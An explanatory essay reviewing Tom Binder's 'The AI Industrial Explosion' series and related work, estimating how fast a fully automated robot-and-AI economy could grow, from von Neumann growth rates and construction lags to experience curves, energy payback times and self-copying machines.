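If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year. That is faster than the 0.38 a year that American manufacturing data implied after allowing for 10 per cent wear, even though the 0.61 figure also covers power stations and railways. The likely reason is that the fastest-growing mix of industries is weighted towards construction and machinery, which need less capital per dollar of output than refineries or chemical plants.

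But robots and computers cost money, so Binder adds an industry for each. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers. An AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the thinking of about 130 workers. These costs reduce growth from 0.61 to 0.56 a year. The table shows the effect of further adjustments, with each row including those above it.

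| Adjustment | Plants run as now | Emergency operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to start work | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The figures for emergency operation come from a Census Bureau survey of the most that plants could produce in a national emergency, running day and night but stopping for maintenance and tool changes. The last column assumes they never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between these two cases, so before subtracting any consumption it would grow at 0.59 to 0.95 a year and double in 9 to 14 months.

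These rates assume that machines wear out at the same speed however hard they work. That is roughly right for a pipeline, which corrodes even when idle, but not for a lathe. If all wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 0.025 a year lower in emergency operation and 0.09 lower with plants running every hour.

The bottom row comes from a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The best growth rate is (v − ρ)/θ, where v is the von Neumann rate, ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how much people dislike having less now in exchange for more later. Impatience could include the fear that a catastrophe will destroy the investment. Estimates of θ mostly run from 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists gave a mean of 1.35. With that value and no impatience, people would reinvest about three-quarters of output. Nobody knows whether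 people would behave this way if output doubled every year, so this row is much less certain than the ones above it.

To grow as fast as possible, the economy would have to raise construction from about 5 to 20 per cent of output, and machinery from 1 to 17 per cent. Making robots would account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Shifting to this mix would take several years.

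In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making a robot body ten times as expensive and requiring ten times as much computing reduces growth in emergency operation by about 40 per cent, from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. The economy would still double in a year and a half, but the result does not support his claim that, because robots and computers are such a small part of output, even a tenfold increase in their cost would not significantly affect growth. He had revised the figures in May 2026, three months before he wrote the article that makes this claim, to make the costs of robots and computing more realistic.

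### The same calculation for other countries

The American accounts might give an unusually high growth rate. To check, *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The data come from different tables, which divide each economy into only 45 industries.

Sixteen of the countries have growth rates between 0.39 a year (Germany, doubling in about 1.8 years) and 0.68 (France, doubling in about 1.0 years). Their mean is 0.54, the same as the American figure in these tables. The other two results are suspiciously high. Ireland's 1.14 comes from multinational companies reporting profits there on goods they make elsewhere, and Britain's 0.92 seems to come from faulty data on capital.

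The coarser tables give the United States a rate about 11 per cent lower than the detailed ones. Binder thinks finer tables would raise the other countries' rates too. Combining industries hides which ones need little capital, so the calculation can't favour them.

The check makes it unlikely that the result depends on something peculiar to American industry. It is a weaker test of the method, since a mistaken assumption about robots or capital would affect all 18 countries similarly. It also leaves out China, which makes most of the world's humanoids, because Binder could not find reliable data. He expects China's rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

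### How waiting slows growth

A new factory produces nothing until someone has built it, installed the machines and got them working. A one-industry economy shows how much this *construction lag* matters. Suppose that each dollar of working capital produces a dollars of new capital a year and nothing wears out. Without a lag, the economy grows at the rate a. With a lag of L years, the capital that starts work today is what the economy made L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate is therefore

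g = a × e^(−gL)

The unknown g appears on both sides of the equation, so we find it by guessing and correcting. Suppose a is 0.8 and the lag is half a year. A first guess of 0.8 for g makes the right-hand side 0.54. Putting 0.54 back in gives 0.61, putting that in gives 0.59, and the results soon settle at about 0.59. The six-month lag therefore lengthens the doubling time by less than four months, from about 10 months to 14.

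Lags cancel a larger share of the gains as growth speeds up. With the same half-year lag, doubling a to 1.6 raises growth to 0.98, and doubling it again to 3.2 raises growth to about 1.5. Over the two doublings, capital becomes four times as productive, but growth becomes only about two and a half times as fast. Beyond a certain point, an economy would gain more by finishing factories sooner than by making them more productive.

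*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives separate lags to buildings and equipment, which each make up about half the capital. With plants in emergency operation, growth falls from 0.79 a year to 0.58 if both lags are half a year, which is close to the one-industry result. It falls to 0.46 if the lag is half a year for equipment and two years for buildings. Even then, the economy doubles in a year and a half.

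Waiting also costs ordinary investors money, but much less. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a two-year wait adds about 10 per cent to the cost of a factory. In an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, capital put to use immediately could grow to almost five times its original amount in those two years.

The lag in these calculations is shorter than the construction time. If workers add materials steadily over a year, the first loads sit unused for a year and the last for hardly any time, so the average lag is six months. Binder's main estimate uses lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A six-month lag implies that a factory takes about a year to build, which is within the one to two years that most take now. He thinks robot crews working day and night could finish one in three to six months.

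His best example of fast building is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took 168 days to construct but eight months to reach trial production. A lag that covers only construction omits the period afterward, when nearly all the capital has been spent but the factory produces little.

A later part of the series addresses this problem by giving each industry its own lags, including extra time to start up plants such as chip factories and smelters. It also counts the time goods spend in production, about 90 days for the most advanced chips. The resulting growth rate is 0.68 a year, which includes the cost of robots and computing but not any rise in mining costs. This estimate assumes that AI eliminates the time companies now spend on permits and that crews always build as fast as the fastest projects on record. Concrete would still need time to harden, and new chip plants would still need time to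 reduce their defects.

### Without offices, and with old steel mills

All these growth rates are for robots working in factories designed for people and using methods that companies chose when labour was expensive. Binder expects growth to be considerably faster once production methods change. In the third part of his series, he considers changes that need no new science.

The most certain gain comes from leaving out what only human workers need, such as offices, canteens, payroll departments and excavator cabs. This raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Robots clearly don't need offices, but some of the other cuts are rough guesses, such as a uniform 10 per cent saving on factories and vehicles that no longer have to accommodate people.

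Another gain comes from building equipment that doesn't last as long. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years. A machine that lasts that long makes almost all of its output when it is a negligible part of industry, so cheaper machines that wear out sooner would be a better investment. How much cheaper they could be is uncertain, because a foundation still has to bear the same load and a cable has to carry the same current. The more ambitious estimates of the saving on each kind of equipment come from the AI model Claude, which went through the main components and judged which ones engineers could simplify. No measurements support those estimates.

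Better management adds less. American plants at the 90th percentile produce about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs, but AI could fix the causes of only about a third of that gap. Raising every factory's performance by a third of the gap would increase output by roughly 12 per cent, far less than the factor of three that Davidson and Hadshar use for better-run organisations.

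By this estimate, robots and computers would do a person's work for about 8 per cent of the wage, so companies would also choose methods that used more of this labour and less other equipment. Economists have measured how companies respond to small changes in wages, but applying those measurements to a fall of 92 per cent is a large extrapolation.

American companies spent seven decades replacing workers with machines, which increased output per worker but also the capital needed for each tonne of steel. The growth rate that the national tables imply if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. With nearly free labour, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and much more machinery.

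The calculation therefore allows methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, but it can't combine the best features of each. A smelter from 1972 needs buildings and even law firms from 1972, while every robot and computer comes from 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough across the years to compare. The most reliable comparisons use physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, and the least reliable use sales corrected for inflation.

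| Methods of production | Growth per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 |
| No offices or other human facilities | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, plus better management, shorter-lived capital and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6.5 to 6 |
| No human facilities, plus older methods for the most comparable products | 1.12 | 7.5 |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, no human facilities, better management and shorter-lived capital | 1.69 to 1.84 | 5 to 4.5 |

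The central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The lower end is much better supported, since removing human facilities and using the most comparable older methods already gives 1.12. These figures all use the fastest building times and leave out the rising cost of mining and energy, so part of their difference from the earlier estimate of 0.59 comes from more favourable assumptions rather than better methods.

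Old methods also have drawbacks that the tables don't include. Some of the equipment factories have added since 1947 controls pollution, and a country that wanted clean air would have to keep it. Using more labour is also an advantage only if robots are cheap. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, they would do a person's work for about 80 per cent of today's wage, and there would be little reason to bring back the fifty-worker mill.

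### Average plants and new ones

The tables show what the average plant uses, but growth depends on what each additional plant needs. A new steel mill might go beside an existing railway, or it might need a new line and a new power station. Counting public roads and water systems helps, but it only adds the amount that industries use on average.

The capital data may also understate what a new plant costs. Statisticians reduce the value of a factory as it ages, so one that still produces as much as it did when new may be counted at only half its replacement cost. An economy that doubled every year would have to build nearly all its factories new, at full cost. If the average plant were undervalued by half in this way, industries would need twice as much capital as the data imply, which would cut growth in the two-industry example from 0.63 to 0.27. The real error is probably smaller, because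 old machines break down more often and new ones often produce more per dollar. Still, it could affect growth more than anything in the table of adjustments except consumption.

The growth rate of 0.63 doesn't depend on measuring everything in dollars. If we counted energy in kilowatt-hours instead, the number of units needed per dollar of machinery would change, but the machinery needed per unit of energy would change by the same factor in the opposite direction. A more serious problem is that products in the same category can't always replace one another. An ordinary pump and a component for a chip-making machine may both count as machinery, but a shortage of one can't be made up with the other.

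The capital data are especially coarse. They cover only about 70 groups of industries, so the calculation assigns every industry in a group the same amount of capital per dollar of output. This averaging can obscure a slow, expensive step in one supply chain. When a reader raised the example of advanced chips, Binder conceded that a larger industry category might be hiding such a bottleneck. The calculation also excludes foreign trade, so it treats imported goods as if American factories could make them by the methods in the tables.

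The balance assumes fixed methods, so that ten times as much steel takes exactly ten times as much ore, power and equipment. This assumption can bias the result either way. Large-scale production often reduces costs, and engineers can design around a scarce material. But a method that works for a few thousand plants may fail for a million if it relies on a by-product or an unusually good site.

### The robot in the calculation

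The robot is the least realistic part of the model. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that one robot replaces four workers because it works nearly all 8,760 hours in a year, while a person works about 2,000. To replace four people, the robot must work at human speed, do every manual job and hardly ever stop. The Kuavo humanoids at ZhaoFeng's bearing plant take more than twice as long as a skilled worker to load a part. Even if one never stopped, it would replace fewer than two people, and only at that one task.

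Slow or expensive robots would not change the result much, since even the tenfold increase in costs left a doubling time of a year and a half. Robots that couldn't do some essential job would be a different problem, because cheap labour in every other job would not get that one done. The model can't represent this problem because it converts each industry's wages into a quantity of robots and computing, without distinguishing a robot that stacks boxes from one that repairs a furnace.

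It also treats a robot as an ordinary industrial product. It assumes that the robot is made from a blend of the materials used in machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, and that its factory needs as much capital as a car plant. These assumptions are reasonable for the frame and motors, but nobody can say whether they hold for a hand that can do all manual work, since no company makes one.

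The amount of computing needed is even less certain than the price of the robot. It is based on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a computer doing 10^15 calculations a second could plausibly match a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. If the true requirement were a hundred times his central estimate, one server would replace one or two workers instead of 130, and computing would be a major expense. Binder expects the cost of running AI to keep falling, but the calculation is supposed to hold technology fixed.

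*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) concludes that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because national accounts contain no evidence about whether robots will be able to do the work.

### Checking the numbers

Binder thanks Claude for help with all aspects of the project and says he wrote the appendices of *The AI Industrial Explosion* with heavy AI assistance. This doesn't make the appendices wrong, but they contain most of the choices that other researchers would need to check, such as how to match about 60 kinds of equipment and buildings to the industries that make them and how to divide the cost of public roads among users.

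The series has some small inconsistencies. Its first part gives a growth rate of 0.66 a year with a lag of six months for buildings and just over one month for equipment, while its third part gives 0.63 for the same model. The difference changes the doubling time by less than a month. Correcting the calculations would not remove the larger uncertainties, such as the true cost of new plants and the amount of computing per worker.

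## How long would the whole economy take to reach that pace?

Even if robots and AI could do every job tomorrow, the American economy could not immediately grow at its maximum rate, because it mostly makes things for consumers. Machinery is about 1 per cent of its output and would be 17 per cent in the mix of output that grows fastest. A bakery can't make lathes, so the country would have to build a much larger machinery industry, starting with the machines it already has. If that industry doubled every six months, it would take about two years to grow 17-fold. In Binder's model of this transition, electricity output doubles in about four years, then again in another two.

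### Starting from a small automated industry

Suppose investors build a separate, fully automated industry that reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate g. The rest of the economy produces Y a year and sends the new industry a share s of that output as capital. After t years, the automated industry's capital is

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated industry produces as much as everyone else. If it takes k dollars of capital to produce a dollar's worth a year, this happens when K equals kY, which takes

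t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

Suppose g is 0.6 and k is 3. The United States puts about 13 per cent of its output into buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that went to the automated industry, the economy would double in about 4.5 years. If only 0.1 per cent of output did, it would double in about 12.5 years. The amount invested matters much less than the growth rate, because an industry growing this fast becomes ten times as large in less than four years. Halving g to 0.3 would lengthen the two doubling times to about 7 and 23 years.

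This calculation treats all investment as interchangeable, as if a firm that builds houses could supply machine tools. We need to look at industries separately to see which shortages would hold up the transition.

### Planning for 71 industries

Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries, because the version with 398 takes too long to solve. Each industry's equipment limits its output, and at every moment an imaginary planner chooses how much of that capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. Output must cover materials and replacements, as in the calculation of the maximum rate, but also today's consumption and net exports. The planner can invest only what is left.

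In the basic version, living standards therefore don't change. The country also has to make all its additional machinery itself, since net exports can't change. A single country might do better by importing machine tools, but the world could not.

If a planner's goal is far enough in the future, the best plan is to keep the economy in its fastest-growing mix for most of the time, almost regardless of what the goal is. Economists call this result the *turnpike theorem*, after the American word for a toll motorway, because a driver on a long journey will go out of the way to reach the motorway and leave it only near the destination. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years would first shift the economy to its fastest-growing mix, and build shoe factories only towards the end. A planner who wanted the shoes in two years might do better to start on the shoe factories at once.

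### Why electricity is the yardstick

Industries grow at very different speeds during the transition, so they don't all double by the same date. Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, are the slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy, with less spare output to redirect, and because power stations and grids need a lot of capital.

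*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* argues more generally that slow industries matter because each industry's payback time sets an upper limit on how fast the whole economy can grow. Payback time is how long an industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything the industry needs from its suppliers. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

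The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each level if new capital starts work immediately.

| Output compared with today | Plants run as now | Emergency operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

If plants run as they do now, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. By then the economy is close to its maximum growth rate, which in this coarser model means doubling every 1.3 years. An economy that began with the right mix would reach eight times its original size in 3.9 years, so the wrong starting mix adds almost four years, or about two in emergency operation. Even the slower schedule would be faster than China's industrial boom of the 2000s, when the country's electricity output doubled in about six years.

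Part of the gain from emergency operation probably comes from existing power stations. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, American utilities use about 73 per cent of their capacity. Using all of it would raise output by 37 per cent, and doubling today's output would then take only 46 per cent more capacity. But grid operators could not safely run at full capacity, because they keep some plants in reserve for breakdowns and for the hours of highest demand. Factories that ran all night would still make better use of power stations that are now idle at night.

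### Construction time and saving

Power stations take time to build, and people would probably want some of the new output for themselves, so the next table adds a construction lag and limits the share of output that the planner can invest. Each cell shows how many years utilities take to reach two and four times their present output, with plants in emergency operation.

| Share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
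|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent or more | 2.4 and 3.8 | 4.1 and 6.0 | 5.6 and 7.8 |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 and 4.5 | 4.3 and 6.6 | 5.8 and 8.4 |
| 30 per cent | 3.8 and 6.6 | 5.3 and 8.5 | 6.7 and more than 10 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. If half of output is invested and the lag is half a year, the second doubling takes 2.3 years, about half as long as the first. If only 30 per cent of output is invested, it takes 3.2 years, so low investment also delays the later doublings.

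Investing more than about 70 per cent barely helps, because by that point the economy is short of machine tools and building capacity, and extra money can't buy equipment that nobody has made yet. This weakens the argument that countries would invest very heavily because they were racing each other. In *Part 1* of the series, two equal economies can each grow at 0.8 a year, and the one that reinvests everything produces about twice as much after two years as the one that reinvests half. But during the transition, going from 50 per cent to 70 or more brings the first doubling forward by only about two months.

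Binder calls an investment rate of 30 per cent conservative, but by his own figures the economy invests only about 20 per cent today. At 20 per cent, the first doubling takes almost six years without a lag. In the other rows, a half-year lag adds at least a year and a half, so the total would probably exceed seven years. People would have a strong reason to save more, since in the model those who invest 60 to 80 per cent consume more than low savers within a few years. They would still have to wait for that extra consumption, because several industries now sell everything they can spare to consumers, and the economy needs time to add capacity before it can raise all kinds of consumption at once.

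The lags also leave out queues. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* counts only the roughly three months it takes to make a large transformer, although it notes that customers wait years for one. This is reasonable for an economy that already has enough transformer factories. At the start of the transition there would be too few, and the queue would get longer as everyone tried to expand the power supply at once. The 71-industry model can show a general shortage of electrical equipment but not a specific shortage of large transformers, because it puts them in the same industry as household appliances.

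### Why old buildings and machines help so little

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. Binder tests whether converting some of this to industrial use could save years, by letting the planner demolish capital in any industry and recover a fraction of its components for use elsewhere. Even when that fraction is unrealistically high, utilities double only a few months sooner.

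Most existing capital makes things that people still want, so the planner can't divert it without lowering living standards. Much of the rest is housing, which contains little that would help to build a turbine. Letting households postpone purchases of durable goods also makes almost no difference.

The test may undervalue some conversions. A car plant that switches to making robots, as Tesla's did in Fremont, can keep its building, its power connection and many of its suppliers, but the model can only retool a plant by taking it apart. Within a single industry, the model makes conversion too easy, because it assumes that a factory making farm machinery can produce machine tools straight away. Neither error seems likely to change the result much, since converting car plants and tractor factories would not remove the need for new power stations.

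### Robots in the model

With plants in emergency operation, the number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Robots do not limit the economy's growth in this model, because they make up a small share of its capital, and energy and raw materials are harder to expand.

Binder compares this growth with Denain and Rivière's forecasts, which start from factories and parts, and finds the two broadly comparable; the numbers do overlap. If humanoid output reached 10 million a year three years after a surge in demand and doubled in the fourth year, factories would have made about 22 million by then. If output reached only 3 million a year, which Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable, factories would have made about 7 million.

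But Denain and Rivière's figures are for the whole world, and Chinese companies now make nearly all humanoids. Binder's model covers only the United States and doesn't allow extra imports. Twenty million robots would be an optimistic but possible total for the world's factories, but American factories alone would find it far harder to reach. Denain and Rivière also start with an industry that makes 200,000 humanoids a year, while the model's robot industry starts from almost nothing, though Binder allows for an initial delay while the first robot factories open. Denain and Rivière's forecasts can't be used to check the model's later figure of hundreds of millions of robots, or whether power stations could expand as fast as it requires.

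### Without a planner

The model's planner knows from the first day which machines will be scarce in three years and starts building factories to make them, but private investors would have to guess. A company might hesitate to build a transformer factory if it doubted that the boom would last, and several companies might rush into making robots while nobody expanded copper refining. Mistakes like these would make the transition slower than it is in the model.

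Binder still expects heavy investment, because an automated factory would cost little more than an ordinary one and need no workers. Investors would bid against everyone else for machinery and construction crews. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, and companies would restart idle factories because manufacturing had become more profitable. Factory employment might even rise during the boom.

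The model guarantees everyone today's level of consumption, but a market with these rising prices would not. A household wanting a new roof would compete for builders with a company wanting a new factory, and might lose. Industry could then grow faster than in the model, at the household's expense. One reader of *Part 1* worried about people whose wages fall because of robots while the AI boom makes energy and materials more expensive and raises the interest rates on their debts. Governments might well respond by limiting the boom.

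Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since companies today produce things because a person eventually wants them. For the first few doublings, the buyers would mostly be other companies that want machines to make more machines. They would keep buying only if they expected someone to pay for the final products, or if a government wanted industrial power for its own sake. A planner whose goal is growth itself doesn't face this problem.

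### If automation comes gradually

The model also assumes that machines can do every job from the first day. Any jobs that still needed people could become the weak links that Jones and Tonetti expect to limit growth. Binder replies that people who lose their jobs to machines could move into the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. That is more than four doublings, so the shortage would not affect the first doubling.

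This reply depends on people being able to switch to the remaining tasks. Many could learn to carry parts or clean machines within days, but an accountant can't become a high-voltage line technician that quickly. If the remaining tasks all needed scarce skills, growth would depend on how fast people could learn them, even with millions of others looking for work.

But some of the transition could happen before robots are ready. People could work some of the extra shifts that emergency operation requires. Even a fraction of the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed human labour would help build up the machinery and power industries early.

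Investors who expected full automation might start this work years in advance. In the simple calculation with g at 0.6 and 13 per cent of output invested, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. If a tenth of the capital needed for that doubling already existed when full automation arrived, it would take about three years. A country with a large heavy industry might also begin closer to the fastest-growing mix. China, which makes more than half of the world's steel, is the obvious candidate, but Binder's calculations do not include it.

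## Could doubling times fall to weeks or days?

Known production methods might let a fully automated economy double in four to eight months, but faster growth would require new technology. Binder expects that technology to arrive early, because within a few doublings AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones. Davidson and Hadshar think physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling on Forethought's podcast.

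### From steady to accelerating growth

Doubling times would shorten if machines became cheaper to make along an experience curve. Suppose that costs halve, and the growth rate therefore doubles, after every three doublings of the robot stock. If the first doubling takes a year, so do the next two. The three after that take six months each, and the following three take three months each. The total time, 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, approaches six years. If this pattern continued without limit, the number of robots would become infinite at the end of the sixth year. (If costs fell smoothly instead of in steps, this would happen after about 4.8 years.) Growth must therefore fall below this path at some point, but the calculation doesn't show when.

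Davidson and Hadshar think the stock of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. The table shows what this range implies if the first doubling takes a year. The last row goes beyond their range.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling | When the stock would become infinite | Growth in the stock before doublings take less than a week |
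|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 21 per cent | 6 years | 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 13 per cent | 10 years | about a billionfold |
| 10 | 7 per cent | 20 years | about a billion billionfold |

### What the cost data measure

The last row is included because the data behind the range of one to five doublings go up to ten. Costs halved after 1 to 10 doublings of production in chemical industries, 2 to 10 in energy, 1 to 2.5 in hardware and 2 to 5 in a mostly electrical group. The only figure for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. The energy range may matter more than the robot figure, since power stations are among the slowest things to expand. At ten doublings per halving, Earth would run out of room long before the doubling time fell to a week.

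The middle of the three figures comes from a study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which measured how much more research it takes to keep improving technology, rather than how costs fall as production grows. Their figure works as an experience curve only if research grows in step with the number of robots. AI researchers could multiply much faster than robots, which would bring improvements sooner, but they would still need experiments to test their designs.

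Even for industries with good production data, it is hard to tell how much of the fall in cost came from experience. Most of these industries grew over decades, while computers, materials and basic science also improved. If those outside advances caused part of the fall, an industry that went through the same number of doublings in six years would cut its costs by less.

Davidson and Hadshar also warn that some other kind of capital might improve more slowly than robots and slow the whole expansion. Suppose that half the cost of expanding industry is spent on robots, whose cost halves with each doubling, and half on power stations, whose cost halves only after ten doublings. After ten doublings, robots cost a thousandth of what they did, but expansion still costs a quarter as much as before, nearly all of it for power stations.

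Construction lags would also matter far more. An industry that doubled every week would grow by a factor of about 67 million during a half-year lag, so weekly doubling is possible only if nearly everything can be built and started up within weeks.

### How many robots could Earth power?

To see how far the acceleration could go, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many humanoids Earth could support. They expect energy to run short before raw materials do. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the planet. Humanoids as efficient as the human body would use about 100 watts each, so 5 per cent of that sunlight could power 10^14 of them, or about 12,000 for each person alive.

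Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote, so reaching this limit would take a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, it would fall from a year to about nine hours. If it halved after every five, it would fall to about six days. If it halved after every doubling, it would fall to less than a second, which is implausibly short for a machine that has to be assembled.

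This estimate assumes an optimistic energy supply. Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* that covering all the world's land with his solar panels would yield about 6 × 10^15 watts, while the robots would need 10^16. The figure of 100 watts per robot also excludes the power used by the mines, factories and computers that robots depend on. Humanity now uses about 18 × 10^12 watts, or about 2,200 per person. If each robot needed that much, 10^16 watts could support about 4.5 trillion robots, and the middle case would end with a doubling time of about a day.

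The energy needed to build the robots is a much bigger problem. If an 80-kilogram robot takes 50 megajoules per kilogram to make, which is between Binder's figures for steel (13) and aluminium (76), each robot takes 4,000 megajoules. For every robot to build another within a day, industry would need about 46 kilowatts per robot, or 460 times the power the robot itself runs on. With 10^14 robots, doubling in a day would take 23 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

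The starting point may matter even more. Counting from 100,000 humanoids gives 30 doublings, but the power stations and steel mills that must grow with the robots already exist in large numbers. World energy use could grow only about 330-fold, or a little over eight doublings, before Binder's panels covered all the land. If industry as a whole follows the middle curve from there, its doubling time falls from a year to about seven and a half weeks. If the doubling time instead halves once every five doublings, it falls to just under four months. New technologies start from a small base, so some costs could fall faster than this, but the number of robots alone is a poor measure of how much experience industry has left to gain.

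### What bacteria, flies and rats prove

Some living things already double their numbers in weeks or days. According to Davidson and Hadshar, some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies can double in days, and rats can double in about six weeks, a rate that would give roughly 400-fold growth in a year. They put more weight on flies and rats because animals with brains can respond to what they sense, as machines building an industry would have to.

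A population can double in much less time than one animal takes to grow up. If a generation of flies takes two weeks and is 50 times as large as the one before, the population doubles about every two and a half days. Similarly, if factories took two weeks to build and each one helped to build dozens of others at once, the number of factories could double in a few days.

These examples show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made. A rat colony living on grain is a bit like a robot factory that receives finished motors. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a fairer comparison because it builds itself from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. A reader of the forum version of Davidson and Hadshar's paper cites duckweed as evidence that no law of physics requires solar panels to take a year, rather than a day or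 two, to generate as much energy as it took to make them.

But duckweed can't make lathes or other industrial machines. The fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or carry energy over long distances. A fast replicator would have to stop copying itself at some point and start building industrial machines. Davidson and Hadshar suggest it might do this by something like instinct, or on instructions from an AI. No organism comes close to demonstrating this second step, and the added equipment might well make the replicator slower.

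### Why smaller machines could copy themselves faster

Small organisms tend to reproduce faster than large ones, partly for a reason that also applies to machines. Suppose a machine of length L pushes material at speed v through an opening whose area is proportional to L². The machine's volume is proportional to L³, so processing its own volume of material takes a time proportional to L³/(L²v), or L/v. At the same speed, a machine a fifth as long needs a fifth of the time. It also has more surface area per kilogram, so it can take in materials and shed heat more easily.

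An engineer who commented on Binder's series used this argument to estimate a doubling time of about five weeks. The estimate starts with a full-size machine shop, staffed by people, that could duplicate its equipment in about a year. Making everything five times smaller would cut the doubling time to about ten weeks, and running day and night with less durable equipment would cut it to about five. The products would weigh 125 times less than normal ones, but the engineer proposed letting the tiny economy multiply first and then build larger machines.

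The engineer says that ovens, electric motors and anything that depends on heat spreading through a material don't shrink well. A gear a fifth of the size also has to be cut five times as accurately to fit equally well. The shop's suppliers of metal, power and electronics would all have to double in five weeks too.

Energy doesn't rule out such short doubling times. Shrinking a steel part doesn't change the energy needed to make each kilogram. At 50 megajoules per kilogram, copying a machine in five weeks takes about 17 watts per kilogram of machinery, compared with a little over one for a human body. Most of the energy used in copying ends up as heat, but at 17 watts per kilogram fans could remove it. Copying in a day would take about 580 watts per kilogram, and copying in an hour nearly 14,000, almost five times what a powerful kettle puts into a litre of water. A tiny machine could shed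 heat at that rate more easily than a large one, but not if it were surrounded by others producing just as much heat.

The five-week figure is only a rough calculation about processes the engineer imagined. Nobody has built even a full-size machine shop that copies itself without people.

### How fast the power supply could copy itself

Part 4 of Binder's series has the most careful estimate of what physics allows, although it covers only energy. The estimate is based on energy payback time, the time a power system needs to generate the energy used to build it. The growth rate can't exceed one divided by this time, so a system with a payback time of ten days can't double in less than about seven days.

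Binder calculates from American accounts that today's solar power would take about 1.6 years to pay for itself, including everything its suppliers need. An economy that ran on it would double in about 17 months, compared with 7 months for one using today's mix of fuels. Even free energy would cut those 7 months only to about five and a half, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Doubling in weeks would require much faster production of nearly everything.

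Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning raw materials into useful ones, such as iron ore into iron. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio, so large savings have to come from using less material.

With help from Claude, Binder therefore designed a solar panel that resembles the plastic sheeting farmers spread over soil. It has two light-absorbing layers, each half a micrometre thick, and weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the steel staples that hold it down. It only has to last one year. Making a square metre of panel takes about 4.1 megajoules, and that square metre delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates that much energy in 28 hours.

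The rest of the system takes more energy to make than the panel. With batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the time the system needs to generate the energy used to make it rises to about ten days. Electrical equipment, mostly the lines, accounts for over 60 per cent of that energy. If making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the system would still need about three days.

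The factories take energy to build as well. An aluminium smelting cell, for instance, has to run for 16 days before the energy that has gone through it equals the energy that went into building it. As with the cost of robot factories, rapid doubling leaves little time over which to spread this energy. Binder includes it with the equation

1/g = T + Sg

Here g is the daily growth rate and T is 10.4 days, the payback time if factories were free. S measures how much energy the factories tie up, and is 154 when time is in days. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to build factories and process materials raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across four designs, with and without batteries and long power lines, it ranges from 9 to 23 days.

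Some of the inputs are guesses. Claude estimated how much the factories would weigh and how long they would take to build, two to three weeks for most of them. One battery catalyst would have to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The general result doesn't depend on unusually light factories, though, because the doubling time would be 32 days even with factories as capital-heavy as today's.

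Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much below this pace, but says that vehicles, robots and chips might, because their supply chains are longer. If advanced chips still took 90 days to make, an industry that doubled every 16 days would grow about 50-fold between starting a chip and finishing it. Chip plants would have to be far larger relative to the economy than they are now, or work much faster.

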